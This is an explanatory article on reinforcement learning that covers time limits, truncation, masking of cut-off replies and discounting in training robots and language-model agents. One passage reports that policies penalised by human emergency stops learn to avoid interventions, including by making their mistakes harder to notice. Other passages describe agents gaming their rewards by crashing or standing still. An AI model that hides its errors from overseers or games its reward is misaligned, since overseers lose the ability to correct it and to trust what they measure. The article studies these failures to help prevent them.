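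A policy that doesn't receive the time as input can't do this. State A looks the same on every step, so the policy must jump with the same probability each time. If it always jumps, it jumps at once and gets −3. If it jumps with a probability of 0.2 per step, its average return is about −0.97, because early jumps are more likely than late ones. The best it can do is never jump, for a return of 0. Neither longer training nor learning from complete returns instead of bootstrapping helps, because the policy lacks the information it needs to choose correctly. Pardo and colleagues fix this by adding the remaining time to the agent's input as one more number. If the time limit is always the same, the elapsed time is enough.

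A small grid shows both kinds of limit. One corner of the grid is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, and staying still is free. An episode begins in a random cell and lasts three steps at most. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it, with γ = 0.99:

| Agent | Treatment of the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | termination, no clock | heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time |
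| With a clock | termination, remaining time in the input | heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays still |
| With bootstrapping at the limit | truncation, no clock | heads for the goal worth 50 |

The second agent is right if the three steps are a real deadline, and the third is right if they are only a convenience. The first is wrong in both cases because it bootstraps two times out of three, so each extra move multiplies the value of a goal by 0.99 × 2/3, or 0.66. It values the cells one, two, three and four moves from the larger goal at 49, 31, 20 and 12. An agent four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps and loses 3 points if it tries, but the estimate of 12 makes setting out look better than staying still.

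On 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the agent's input made PPO, a widely used training algorithm, perform better and more steadily. With γ = 0.99, agents that weren't given the time often kept up at first and then stalled. As they improved, they fell less and reached the time limit more, so the contradictory targets became more frequent. With γ = 1, their training often broke down altogether. Pardo and colleagues also say that leaving out the time does little harm when the limit is so long that agents rarely reach it, when the discount is steep, or when something else in the input, such as the distance covered, reveals the time.

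An agent that knows its deadline will often take more risks as the deadline approaches. In another task, a car in a slow queue must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with a probability of 50 per cent. Overtaking does so with a probability of 80 per cent but has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With one place and one step to go, overtaking is better, at 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue for the first step and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking at once succeeds with a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The agent with a clock learned to adjust in this way, whereas those without one learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves that depended on the random starting point of training.

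In 300-step episodes with a simulated one-legged hopper, the agent with a clock hopped forward efficiently, then threw itself forward at the end to gain a little more distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. This is good technique in a race, but a designer who wanted a robot that could keep moving would have trained one that falls at 300 steps.

### When the limit is only a convenience

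For a task without a natural end, the agent doesn't need to know how much time is left, and the learner should bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopper this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it went on hopping for at least a million. The value estimate at the end of each episode was higher for a balanced posture than for an off-balance one, so the hopper had nothing to gain from a final lunge.

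The same advantage appeared in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Handling time limits correctly also solved a puzzle about experience replay, the practice of storing past steps and training on them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a large store could badly slow learning on a simple grid. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result, then changed only the treatment of the time limit, and the size of the store made almost no difference. Their explanation is that the places where episodes run out of time change as the agent improves, so old records of time-outs contradict new ones if the learner treats time-outs as endings.

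*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm and physics simulator, running each setting ten times. Bootstrapping at the time limit brought large improvements, especially for a four-legged walker, which often reaches the limit, and a running figure called HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the time limit, so mislabelling the limit affects every episode.

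Bootstrapping at the limit works only if the value estimates there are reliable. If every episode begins from the same position, the agent may never get far enough to learn what later situations are worth, and Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions widely. A designer can also avoid relying on the estimate by letting episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing remainder is negligible. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, calculate how far past it they need to run. If no reward is larger than r_max and the designer accepts an error of at most τ in the return, the number of extra steps is

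$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and an accepted error of 1 per cent of the largest possible return, this gives about 460 steps, the same number that covers all but 1 per cent of the discounted weight. With γ = 1, no finite extension is long enough. Kernbach and colleagues used longer episodes to give the value estimator a head start before the main training on 15 simulated robot tasks, and this reduced the total number of steps needed by 10.4 per cent.

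When an episode is truncated, the value estimate accounts for the reward the agent would have received if the episode had continued. The usual method assumes that nothing the agent does can survive the reset and affect the next episode, and the estimate leaves out any such effects that do occur.

### Endings that the agent can cause or avoid

In the episodes described so far, a time limit ended the episode whatever the agent did. Many episodes also end because of something the agent does, such as falling, crashing or reaching a goal, and training can then favour or discourage ending the episode.

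Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step, to encourage speed, and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 15 steps away. Without discounting, going to the goal gives a return of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Crashing after two steps ends the episode with a higher return of −0.2, so a learner that tries both will learn to crash. The designer can correct this by adding a penalty of more than 0.3 for crashing, raising the goal reward above 1.3, or reducing the step penalty below about 0.077. These thresholds depend on the distance to the goal. From 30 steps away, the crash penalty would have to exceed 1.8.

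Replacing the step penalty with a bonus of 0.1 for every step without a crash creates the opposite problem. Reaching the goal in 15 steps returns 2.5 and ends the episode, while wandering until the time limit of 1,000 steps returns 100. Ending the episode sets all future reward to 0, which raises the return if the agent would otherwise lose reward and lowers it if the agent would otherwise gain reward. Before training, the designer can calculate the returns for quitting at once, stalling until the time limit and completing the task, and check that completing the task gives the highest return from every starting position.

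Reda and colleagues observed both failures in a two-legged walker by varying its survival bonus. The walker earned reward for moving forward, plus a fixed bonus for each time step on which it had not fallen. With a bonus of 0, a basic gait was too hard to discover, and the walker learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance in place and never took a step, because the bonus outweighed everything it could earn by walking. A bonus of 1 produced the best walking by a clear margin. To compare the three policies fairly, they left the bonus out of the test scores, since it would have given the walker that stood still 5 points per time step.

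The hopper of Pardo and colleagues also stalled when it had no clock and γ was 1, actively holding its position to collect the bonus for staying alive. When the remaining time was added to its input, the agent received the same bonus but learned to move forward, so the bonus itself was not at fault in this case. Without the clock, the agent's value estimates were too unreliable for it to learn that hopping was worth the risk of a fall.

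*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which policies continue to learn while a human expert watches and can trigger an emergency stop. Recording the stop as a termination, which seems natural because it ends the episode, led the policy to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate at the actual task collapsed. This happened even when the additional reward used in this stage of training was set to zero, so there was no explicit penalty for interventions. The policy still lost all later reward when it was stopped, and that loss outweighed every other consideration, including the term that was supposed to keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

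They fixed this by recording the stop as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the learner keeps using the value estimate for the next state, as if the task had continued. The stop itself then carries no penalty, and a designer who wants to discourage the behaviour that led to it can add an explicit penalty of a suitable size. Anyone who tracked only the falling intervention rate would have thought the training was succeeding, because the fault was visible only in the success rate. A policy can reduce interventions by doing the task better, by avoiding anything an expert would object to, or by making its mistakes harder to notice, and treating the stop as a termination encourages all three.

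### Answers cut off at the token limit

A language model learning to solve mathematical problems may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives an answer. A reply that reaches the maximum length stops there, often without an answer. The automatic checker marks replies without an answer as wrong.

Scoring a cut-off reply as a failure treats a truncation as a termination. Even if the reply was on its way to the right answer, training makes every token in it less likely, including the sound steps. The obvious remedy is to estimate the value of the unfinished reply, but most language model training has no value estimator. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, instead samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Engineers have therefore used other remedies.

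Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tested two of them while training Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, on mathematics. The first was masking, which means leaving cut-off replies out of the update so that training neither encourages nor discourages them. The second was a gradual penalty for length. With a maximum of 20,480 tokens, the penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then grows in a straight line to −1 at the maximum. A correct reply normally earns 1, so one of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Under a hard limit alone, a reply that finishes one token before the maximum can earn the full 1, while one that needs a token more earns −1. (A discount applied to every token also favours short replies, though less directly.)

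Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students:

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of cut-off replies | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token, whatever the length of the reply | 42 |
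| + skipping questions that the model gets always right or always wrong | 50 |

Masking raised accuracy by six points, more than any other change except the last. Each row includes the changes above it, so the six points measure what masking adds to the basic method. It could add more or less to the finished system.

Later work found that the benefit of masking depends on how many replies the limit cuts off. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a smaller model in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and compared masking with a negative reward at each. At the start of the first stage, the limit cut off about 30 per cent of replies, and masking clearly helped. It helped less in the second stage and made almost no difference in the third. In the fourth, masking made results worse. The model trained without it scored 71.4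 per cent on AIME 2024, against 70.2 with it, and 48.0 against 45.1 on a set of recent programming problems. The model trained without masking also gave shorter replies. Even when the test limit was raised to 64,000 tokens, it scored higher on all four benchmarks, though by less than a point on the two mathematics tests.

The same experiments showed that training first under a tight limit can improve later results. During the first stage, the average reply shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on the 2025 competition dropped from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent. But the model then reached 56.7 per cent in the second stage, while one that skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tight limit taught the model to reason concisely, which helped once the limit was raised.

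Masking can encourage long replies, because a reply that runs over the limit can't lose any reward. *UloRL* (2025), which trains on very long replies, reports that masking made replies grow rapidly. It also found that the gradual penalty worked no better than scoring cut-off replies as wrong, so it scored them as wrong. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither masking nor the gradual penalty helped on a number puzzle. Masking produced the longest replies, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, which left the model too little room to try different approaches.

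The most serious failure appears when training includes a value estimator. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they masked cut-off replies in training both the policy and the value estimator, the average reward among completed replies rose, but the share of replies cut off approached 100 per cent and the average reward over all replies stayed low.

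A proof for a simplified setting, where each reply counts as a single action, shows why this can happen. If the value estimator learns only from completed replies, the update maximises the average reward among those replies. By that measure, a policy that completes 10 replies in 100 and gets 9 right, scoring 90 per cent, beats one that completes all 100 and gets 60 right. The objective does not penalise the first policy for the 90 replies that run over the length limit.

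They correct this by masking cut-off replies in the policy update but still training the value estimator on them. Suppose half the replies to a question run over the limit and earn 0, while the completed ones average 0.6. An estimator trained only on completed replies predicts 0.6, so the average push on a completed reply is zero. An estimator trained on all replies predicts 0.3, so completed replies get an average push of +0.3, and finishing becomes more likely. The push disappears if completed replies score no better on average than cut-off ones, for instance on a question so hard that the model never gets it right.

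The correction helped but did not make training stable. Two of three runs on the programming problems still collapsed. On mathematics, masking only the policy update reached a best score of 60.7 per cent on AIME 2024, below the 64.1 per cent reached without masking. Zhou and colleagues obtained stable training, and a score of 65.5 per cent, only after two further changes that kept questions with erratic rewards from dominating the value estimator.

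These results are easier to reconcile if we separate length limits that will also apply when people use the model from those that apply only in training. If the limit will apply in use, an unfinished reply is a failure and scoring it as one is correct, though a model that starts out far too wordy may need masking until it learns to finish. If the limit is only a convenience for training and users will allow much longer replies, scoring unfinished replies as wrong teaches the model to be briefer than users need, although Liu and colleagues' results at 64,000 tokens suggest that this is not necessarily harmful. In either case, an engineer who masks should track the share of replies cut off and the average reward over all replies, since the average over completed replies can rise while the model is getting worse.

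### Long runs by agents

A language model that works as an agent, searching the web or operating a computer over many turns, can run out of turns as well as tokens. It can also fill its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some training programs discard such runs. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks any run that uses too many turns, exceeds the length limit or ends without a final answer, because these runs made training unstable. By the reasoning of Zhou and colleagues, this removes any direct penalty for never answering, so the share of masked runs is again worth monitoring. In their own multi-turn search experiments, accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero, both without masking and when only the policy update was masked. Their full method avoided the collapse.

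*CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, points out that dropping the rest of a run when its context overflows removes the late turns, which decide success or failure, so training concentrates on how the agent begins. *CUA-Gym* instead cuts the run into slices, each of which replaces older turns with short text placeholders to make room for new observations. The model learns from the actions in every slice except those that still overflow, which are fewer than 1 per cent.

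*ECHO* (2026) also divides a long run into segments that fit the context, and gives every segment the same learning signal, based on the outcome of the whole run. The context can then fill up several times without ending the episode, and an early search that proves useful 50 turns later still gets credit. This approach uses more computation because, according to *ECHO*, agents that summarise their earlier work to free up context take more turns, write longer replies and need more time to generate them.

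A designer may also cut runs short on purpose. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) proposes stopping a run once the agent has lost track of the problem, so that the useless turns that follow don't distort the credit for earlier ones. But a run can be stopped too soon. The researchers took runs of up to ten turns and cut a random share of them off at the third, and the more runs they cut, the less credit the early exploratory actions received. An agent that spends its first turns asking questions needs later turns to use the answers. If the run stops at turn three, the reward reflects the turns spent asking but not the benefit of the answers.

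## Discounting in the training of language models

Most training of language models uses no discount. An automatic checker looks at the finished answer and gives it a single reward R, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the discount factor is 1. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all the software for such training sets γ = 1, and that researchers have rarely explored other values. If the steps of an episode run from 1 to T and the reward comes with the last one, the return for step t is

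$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$$

With γ = 1, the return equals R at every step. The first token of a correct answer gets as much credit as the last, and a correct answer of 20,000 tokens receives the same reward as one of 200.

One reason for this choice is that answers are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school arithmetic, 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens for hard competition problems, and 10 to more than 100 turns for agents that use tools. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME competition. With γ = 0.999 per token, the first token of an answer of that length would get about a ten-billionth of the reward.

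Another reason for not discounting is the popularity of GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average of its group. To use it for agents, engineers often treat the whole multi-turn interaction as a single action. The episode then has only one step, so there are no later rewards for γ to discount. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, which presents a library of training tasks for language-model agents, that this fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to solve a task quickly.

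A γ below 1 gives a model an incentive to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. With γ = 0.999 per token, a correct answer of 100 tokens has a return of 0.91 at its first token, and one of 200 tokens has a return of 0.82. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so discounting doesn't directly discourage long failures. If the designer scores wrong answers as −1 instead, discounting rewards delay, because a failure after 200 tokens has a return of −0.82, compared with −0.91 after 100 tokens. A designer can avoid this by scoring failures as 0 or by applying the discount only to positive rewards.

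### Accuracy first, brevity second

Long answers take time and cost money, so a preference for short ones is attractive as long as accuracy doesn't suffer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mild enough discount favours shorter answers without reducing accuracy, and tests the approach on mathematics problems.

Their argument starts from an approximation. An answer that succeeds at step τ has a return of γ^(τ−1) at the start, and an answer that fails has a return of 0. When γ is close to 1, γ^(τ−1) is close to 1 − (1−γ)(τ−1). Averaging over all answers gives

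$$J \approx p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

where J is the expected return, p is the share of answers that succeed and L is the average length of the successful ones. A change in p affects J almost in full, while a change in L matters only in proportion to 1 − γ.

Suppose one policy solves 91 per cent of problems in 200 tokens each, and another solves 90 per cent in 100 tokens. With γ = 0.9999 their returns are 0.892 and 0.891, so the more accurate policy has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0.999 the returns are 0.746 and 0.815, so the policy that uses fewer tokens has a much higher return. The ranking switches at a γ of about 0.99989.

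The theorem covers any finite set of policies, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each answer. Each set has a threshold below 1. When the discount factor is between this threshold and 1, the best policies all have the highest success rate in the set and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful answers. These policies are called Blackwell optimal. In the approximation, the length term shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1, while any difference in success rates stays the same size, so the policy with the higher success rate eventually scores higher. If the success rates are equal, only the lengths differ. The set needn't contain every conceivable policy, so the theorem can apply to the policies that a particular network can represent. However, the finished model must pick its most probable token every time, which leaves only finitely many policies up to a given maximum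 length.

The theorem doesn't provide a usable value of γ, since this threshold is as hard to calculate as others for Blackwell optimality. A single γ for a collection of problems must also exceed the highest threshold among them, so a discount that suits the easy problems may be too strong for the hardest. The approximation is reliable only when 1 − γ is small compared with the inverse of the maximum length. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, its error is at most 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the bound on the error is 2.1, which is too large to be useful because the return can't exceed 1.

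### Shorter answers to mathematics problems

For their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues had the models write their reasoning between tags and give the answer afterwards. The reward for a reply was

$$\gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where K is the number of tokens between the reasoning tags, r_correct is 1 or 0, and r_format is a reward for using the tags properly. When they discounted the whole reply instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by between half a point and one point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from a long whole number.

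The factor γ^K applies to the reply as a whole, so all its tokens get the same discounted reward. A long answer therefore receives less reward than a short one, but its first token gets as much credit as its last. This differs from the formula at the start of the section, in which early steps also get less credit than late ones.

Strong pressure towards brevity can make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and regularly replaced that copy with the current policy. This limited how much the policy could change in each stretch of training while still allowing a large change over many stretches. Shorter answers also give a discounted run less text to learn from, so where this mattered they adjusted the number of answers sampled so that the discounted and undiscounted runs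 processed a similar total number of tokens.

The models in the first four rows of the table trained on the same kind of problem as the test, and those in the last four rows trained on a separate collection of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 217.6 | 170.1 |
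| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 553.7 | 318.1 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522.1 | 437.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1 | 34.8 | 797.6 | 684.0 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy changed by little more than a point in either direction. The two larger models also gained about ten points on a 2023 American school competition, but that test has few questions, and the training data included problems from earlier years of the competition.

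Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ for each model, kept those that matched the training accuracy of the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The table therefore shows that a search could find a harmless discount for these models and problems. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also reduce its accuracy.

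The usual form of GRPO gives another reason not to assume that a γ very close to 1 has only a weak effect. It divides the difference between each reply's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. On a question that the model always gets right, the rewards differ only because the replies differ in length. The division enlarges these differences to about the same size whether γ is 0.999 or 0.99999, so training pushes almost equally hard towards the shortest reply. The theorem describes the policy with the highest expected return, while this rescaling changes how much each question counts during training. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy probably matters most on such questions, because nothing else keeps the replies from getting shorter.

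### Losses on tasks with many turns

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found that discounting did considerable harm to agents. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents carry out errands across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off the others. AppWorld's automatic tests check the final state of the apps, but during training Ma and colleagues ran them after every turn and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share of tests that passed. Each turn's credit had two parts. One compared the whole run's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, and the other was the discounted return from that turn onwards. The discount applied per turn, so with γ = 0.95 a reward lost 5 per cent of its value for each turn of delay.

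Changing γ from 0.95 to 1 raised the share of tasks completed from 68.5 to 71.5 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2 to 78.2 per cent at 9 billion, and from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent at 35 billion. With the discount, the larger models did no better than the smallest. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the discounted runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 points at the largest size. The gain of 3 points for the smallest model could be chance, but the gains of 10 and 13 points are harder to attribute to chance. For GiGPO, another training method that uses γ = 0.95 by default, the same change raised the share by 17 points at the largest size and by almost nothing at the smallest.

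To find out which tasks the discount affected, Ma and colleagues sorted the 168 test tasks by how often models trained with GRPO had solved them:

| Model size and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 (%) | Success, γ = 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
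| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 9.8 |

Runs became shorter at every level of difficulty, and most of the drop in successes was on medium and hard tasks. The smaller model's success rate on easy tasks hardly fell, but the 9-billion-parameter model's fell by more than 6 points, although Ma and colleagues say that performance on easy tasks was hardly affected.

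Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a length tax. If an agent adds a turn that leaves the apps unchanged, perhaps to read a list before editing it, all later rewards arrive one turn later. The return of every earlier turn then falls by 1 − γ times the discounted value of those rewards. With γ = 0.95 this is 5 per cent of that value, whether the extra turn was idle or necessary. In the training records, when every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5 and 16 per cent. Training made eight attempts at each task, so chance alone would give about 12 per cent.

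Another of their experiments applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, so that it could only favour shorter successes over longer ones. This was safe for the smallest model, but at 9 billion parameters overall completion still fell from 78.2 to 73.6 per cent, and success on hard tasks fell from 19.4 to 15.4 per cent. The same network handles all the tasks, so the brevity it learns on easy ones can carry over to tasks that need more turns.

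These experiments don't test a purely discounted objective, because the credit from comparing whole runs always used an undiscounted score. With γ = 0.95, that credit and the credit for turns favoured different policies, and some of the harm may come from this conflict. The losses with GiGPO suggest that the problem isn't limited to one method, although GiGPO also combines the two kinds of credit.

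### Finding a faster strategy

Discounting across turns can also improve behaviour. Liu, Sims and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which guesses near the middle of the remaining range and needs at most six guesses. With γ = 0.9 per turn, the model learned this strategy. In an example from training with γ = 0.999, the model used all ten guesses and repeated one of them.

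The stronger discount helped because it widened the gap in return between binary search and slower strategies. Suppose a correct guess earns 1 and the model has 50 turns. Counting upwards from 1 always succeeds eventually, so with γ = 1 it scores as well as binary search. With γ = 0.999, binary search has an average return of 0.996 and counting has 0.976, a difference that training noise can easily hide. With γ = 0.9, the averages are 0.67 and 0.20.

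In *GEM*, Liu and colleagues say that GRPO can't use a γ below 1 when it treats a whole interaction as one action, which they count as a weakness of GRPO. Ma and colleagues cite the paper for the broader claim that such a γ is incompatible with training that compares groups of attempts. Liu and colleagues propose a method that calculates a separate return for every turn, then subtracts the batch's average return and divides by the standard deviation. This allows any γ, and they used 0.9 for games and for questions that require searching. They note that teams using GRPO get quick solutions by tuning the maximum number of turns instead, though with a hard limit, a run that needs one more turn gets no reward.

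The number game is well suited to discounting. Almost any orderly strategy will find the number within 50 turns, so a shorter run doesn't reduce the chance of success, and the number of turns is a good measure of how well the model reasons. But an errand in AppWorld may involve looking up a contact, checking a calendar and changing several settings, and an agent that skips one of these steps may fail.

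### How much success an extra turn must bring

The same discount can be useful on one task and harmful on another. In one example, an agent can choose between a quick method, which takes five turns and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a careful method, which takes ten turns and always succeeds. Success earns a reward of 1 on the last turn.

| γ per turn | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
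| 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.95⁴ = 0.652 | 0.95⁹ = 0.630 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99⁴ = 0.768 | 0.99⁹ = 0.914 |

With γ = 0.95, training favours the method that fails one time in five. With γ = 0.99 it favours the careful one, and the order changes at about 0.956. In general, m extra turns are worthwhile when

$$\gamma^{m} > \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

where the p's are the success rates of the shorter and the longer method. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn must raise the success rate by about 5 per cent of its current value to pay for itself, and at γ = 0.99 by about 1 per cent. If both methods succeed equally often, as in the number game, the shorter one wins at any γ below 1, and a lower γ only makes the difference easier to learn.

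Under this rule, a fixed γ also removes more of the reward as tasks get longer. In the number game, a success on the sixth guess keeps 59 per cent of its reward at γ = 0.9. In AppWorld, a success on turn 31 keeps only 21 per cent at γ = 0.95, even though this γ is closer to 1. A designer who wants a 30-turn success to keep at least 90 per cent of its reward needs a γ of about 0.996.

The worked case doesn't explain all of the harm from discounting in AppWorld. On hard tasks, the 9-billion model trained with γ = 1 succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time in about 31 turns, a return of roughly 0.041 when discounted at 0.95. The model trained with γ = 0.95 succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time in about 24 turns, a return of roughly 0.030. So the policy trained without the discount was better even by the discounted measure. The calculation is rough, because the turn counts include failed runs and it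 ignores rewards for partial progress, but it suggests that training at γ = 0.95 failed to find a policy that scores higher on its own objective. One likely cause is that habits spread from easy tasks to hard ones. Another is that the first turns of a long run got so little credit that the model learned little about how to begin.

This second cause may help explain why Ayoub and colleagues avoided such losses. Their method lowers the reward for a long answer without giving its early tokens less credit than its later ones. They also chose γ to preserve accuracy, while Ma and colleagues compared γ = 1 with GiGPO's default value. No experiment described here applies both forms of discount to the same tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

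On some tasks, an agent succeeds more often when it can take more steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix real software and varied the number of tool calls it could make. Its success rate was 3 per cent with 10 calls, 18 per cent with 25 and 22 per cent with 40, though the longer runs also had room for more text. If the agent used all 15 extra calls, the rise from 18 to 22 per cent would increase its expected discounted reward only if γ were above 0.987 per call. A designer who thinks the extra repairs are worth any reasonable amount of computation should use a higher γ than that, or not discount at all.

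### Discounting by the token and by the turn

Wang and Ammanabrolu also varied γ directly and found that values below 1 made results worse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short text adventures in which the agent moves between two rooms and completes a four-action quest. With all other settings equal, the model succeeded in 78 per cent of test games at γ = 1 and 66 per cent at γ = 0.99.

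Each step here is a token, so a γ of 0.99 can discount more steeply than the 0.95 of Ma and colleagues or the 0.9 of Liu and colleagues. If a turn contains 100 tokens, 0.99 per token amounts to 0.37 per turn, and matching a γ of 0.95 per turn would require about 0.9995 per token. The result is therefore evidence against discounting steeply by the token, but it doesn't show that 0.99 per turn would be harmful.

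The evidence is also fairly limited, since it comes from one small model on one type of game, early in training, with 100 test games for each setting. A difference of 12 points is a little under twice its standard error. Halving the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model lowered success by the same 12 points, so γ wasn't unusually important among the settings tested. The recommendation of γ = 1 is reasonable for short quests with a reward at the end, where the agent gains little from finishing a turn or two sooner.

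### Keeping the final reward undiscounted

A designer may want nearby turns to share credit without making long runs less valuable. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search for information. After each tool call, it measures the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. The call earns credit if that probability has risen. For example, halving the remaining gap earns about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

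A search may return only a list of links, and the useful evidence appears on the next turn, when the agent opens one. To give the search some of the credit, Tao and colleagues take a weighted average of the progress on the current turn and the next few, with later turns discounted. Suppose the average covers two turns, the discount factor is 0.9, the search makes no progress and opening the page makes 0.69 of progress. The search then gets 0.9 × 0.69 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.33.

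The reward for the outcome of the whole run is added separately, without a discount, so a successful agent keeps that reward however many turns it takes. Turns close to the end also get a discounted share of the outcome. The discount mainly determines how far back the credit for a useful discovery reaches. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, the full method raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 35.6, but this result doesn't show how much the discount contributed.

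### Fading credit at γ = 1

Credit for early steps can fade even when γ is 1. This happens in methods such as PPO that train a value estimator and use it to calculate the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the learner expected. The usual formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V is the value estimate and r_t is the reward at step t. The surprise δ_t is the amount by which the reward plus the new estimate exceeds the old estimate. λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1, controls the weight given to later surprises. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). With λ = 0, only the surprise at the current step counts.

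Suppose a reply has 1,000 tokens and earns a reward of 1, but the estimator has learned nothing useful and predicts 0.5 after every token. The only surprise is at the end, and it equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of 0.5. With λ = 0.95 per token, a token 100 places before the end gets about 0.003, and one 500 places before gets practically nothing, even though γ is 1.

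Unlike γ, λ doesn't change which policy is best. If the value estimates are accurate, a mistake at token 200 lowers the estimate at once, so the surprise appears at that token. A low λ then reduces noise with little drawback. If the estimates are poor, the signal of success or failure has to pass back from the end of the answer, and λ determines how much of it reaches earlier tokens. Wang and Ammanabrolu, who apply the formula to individual tokens, note that every earlier token gets some advantage through the value estimates. In a long answer, that amount may be too small for the model to learn from until the estimator improves.

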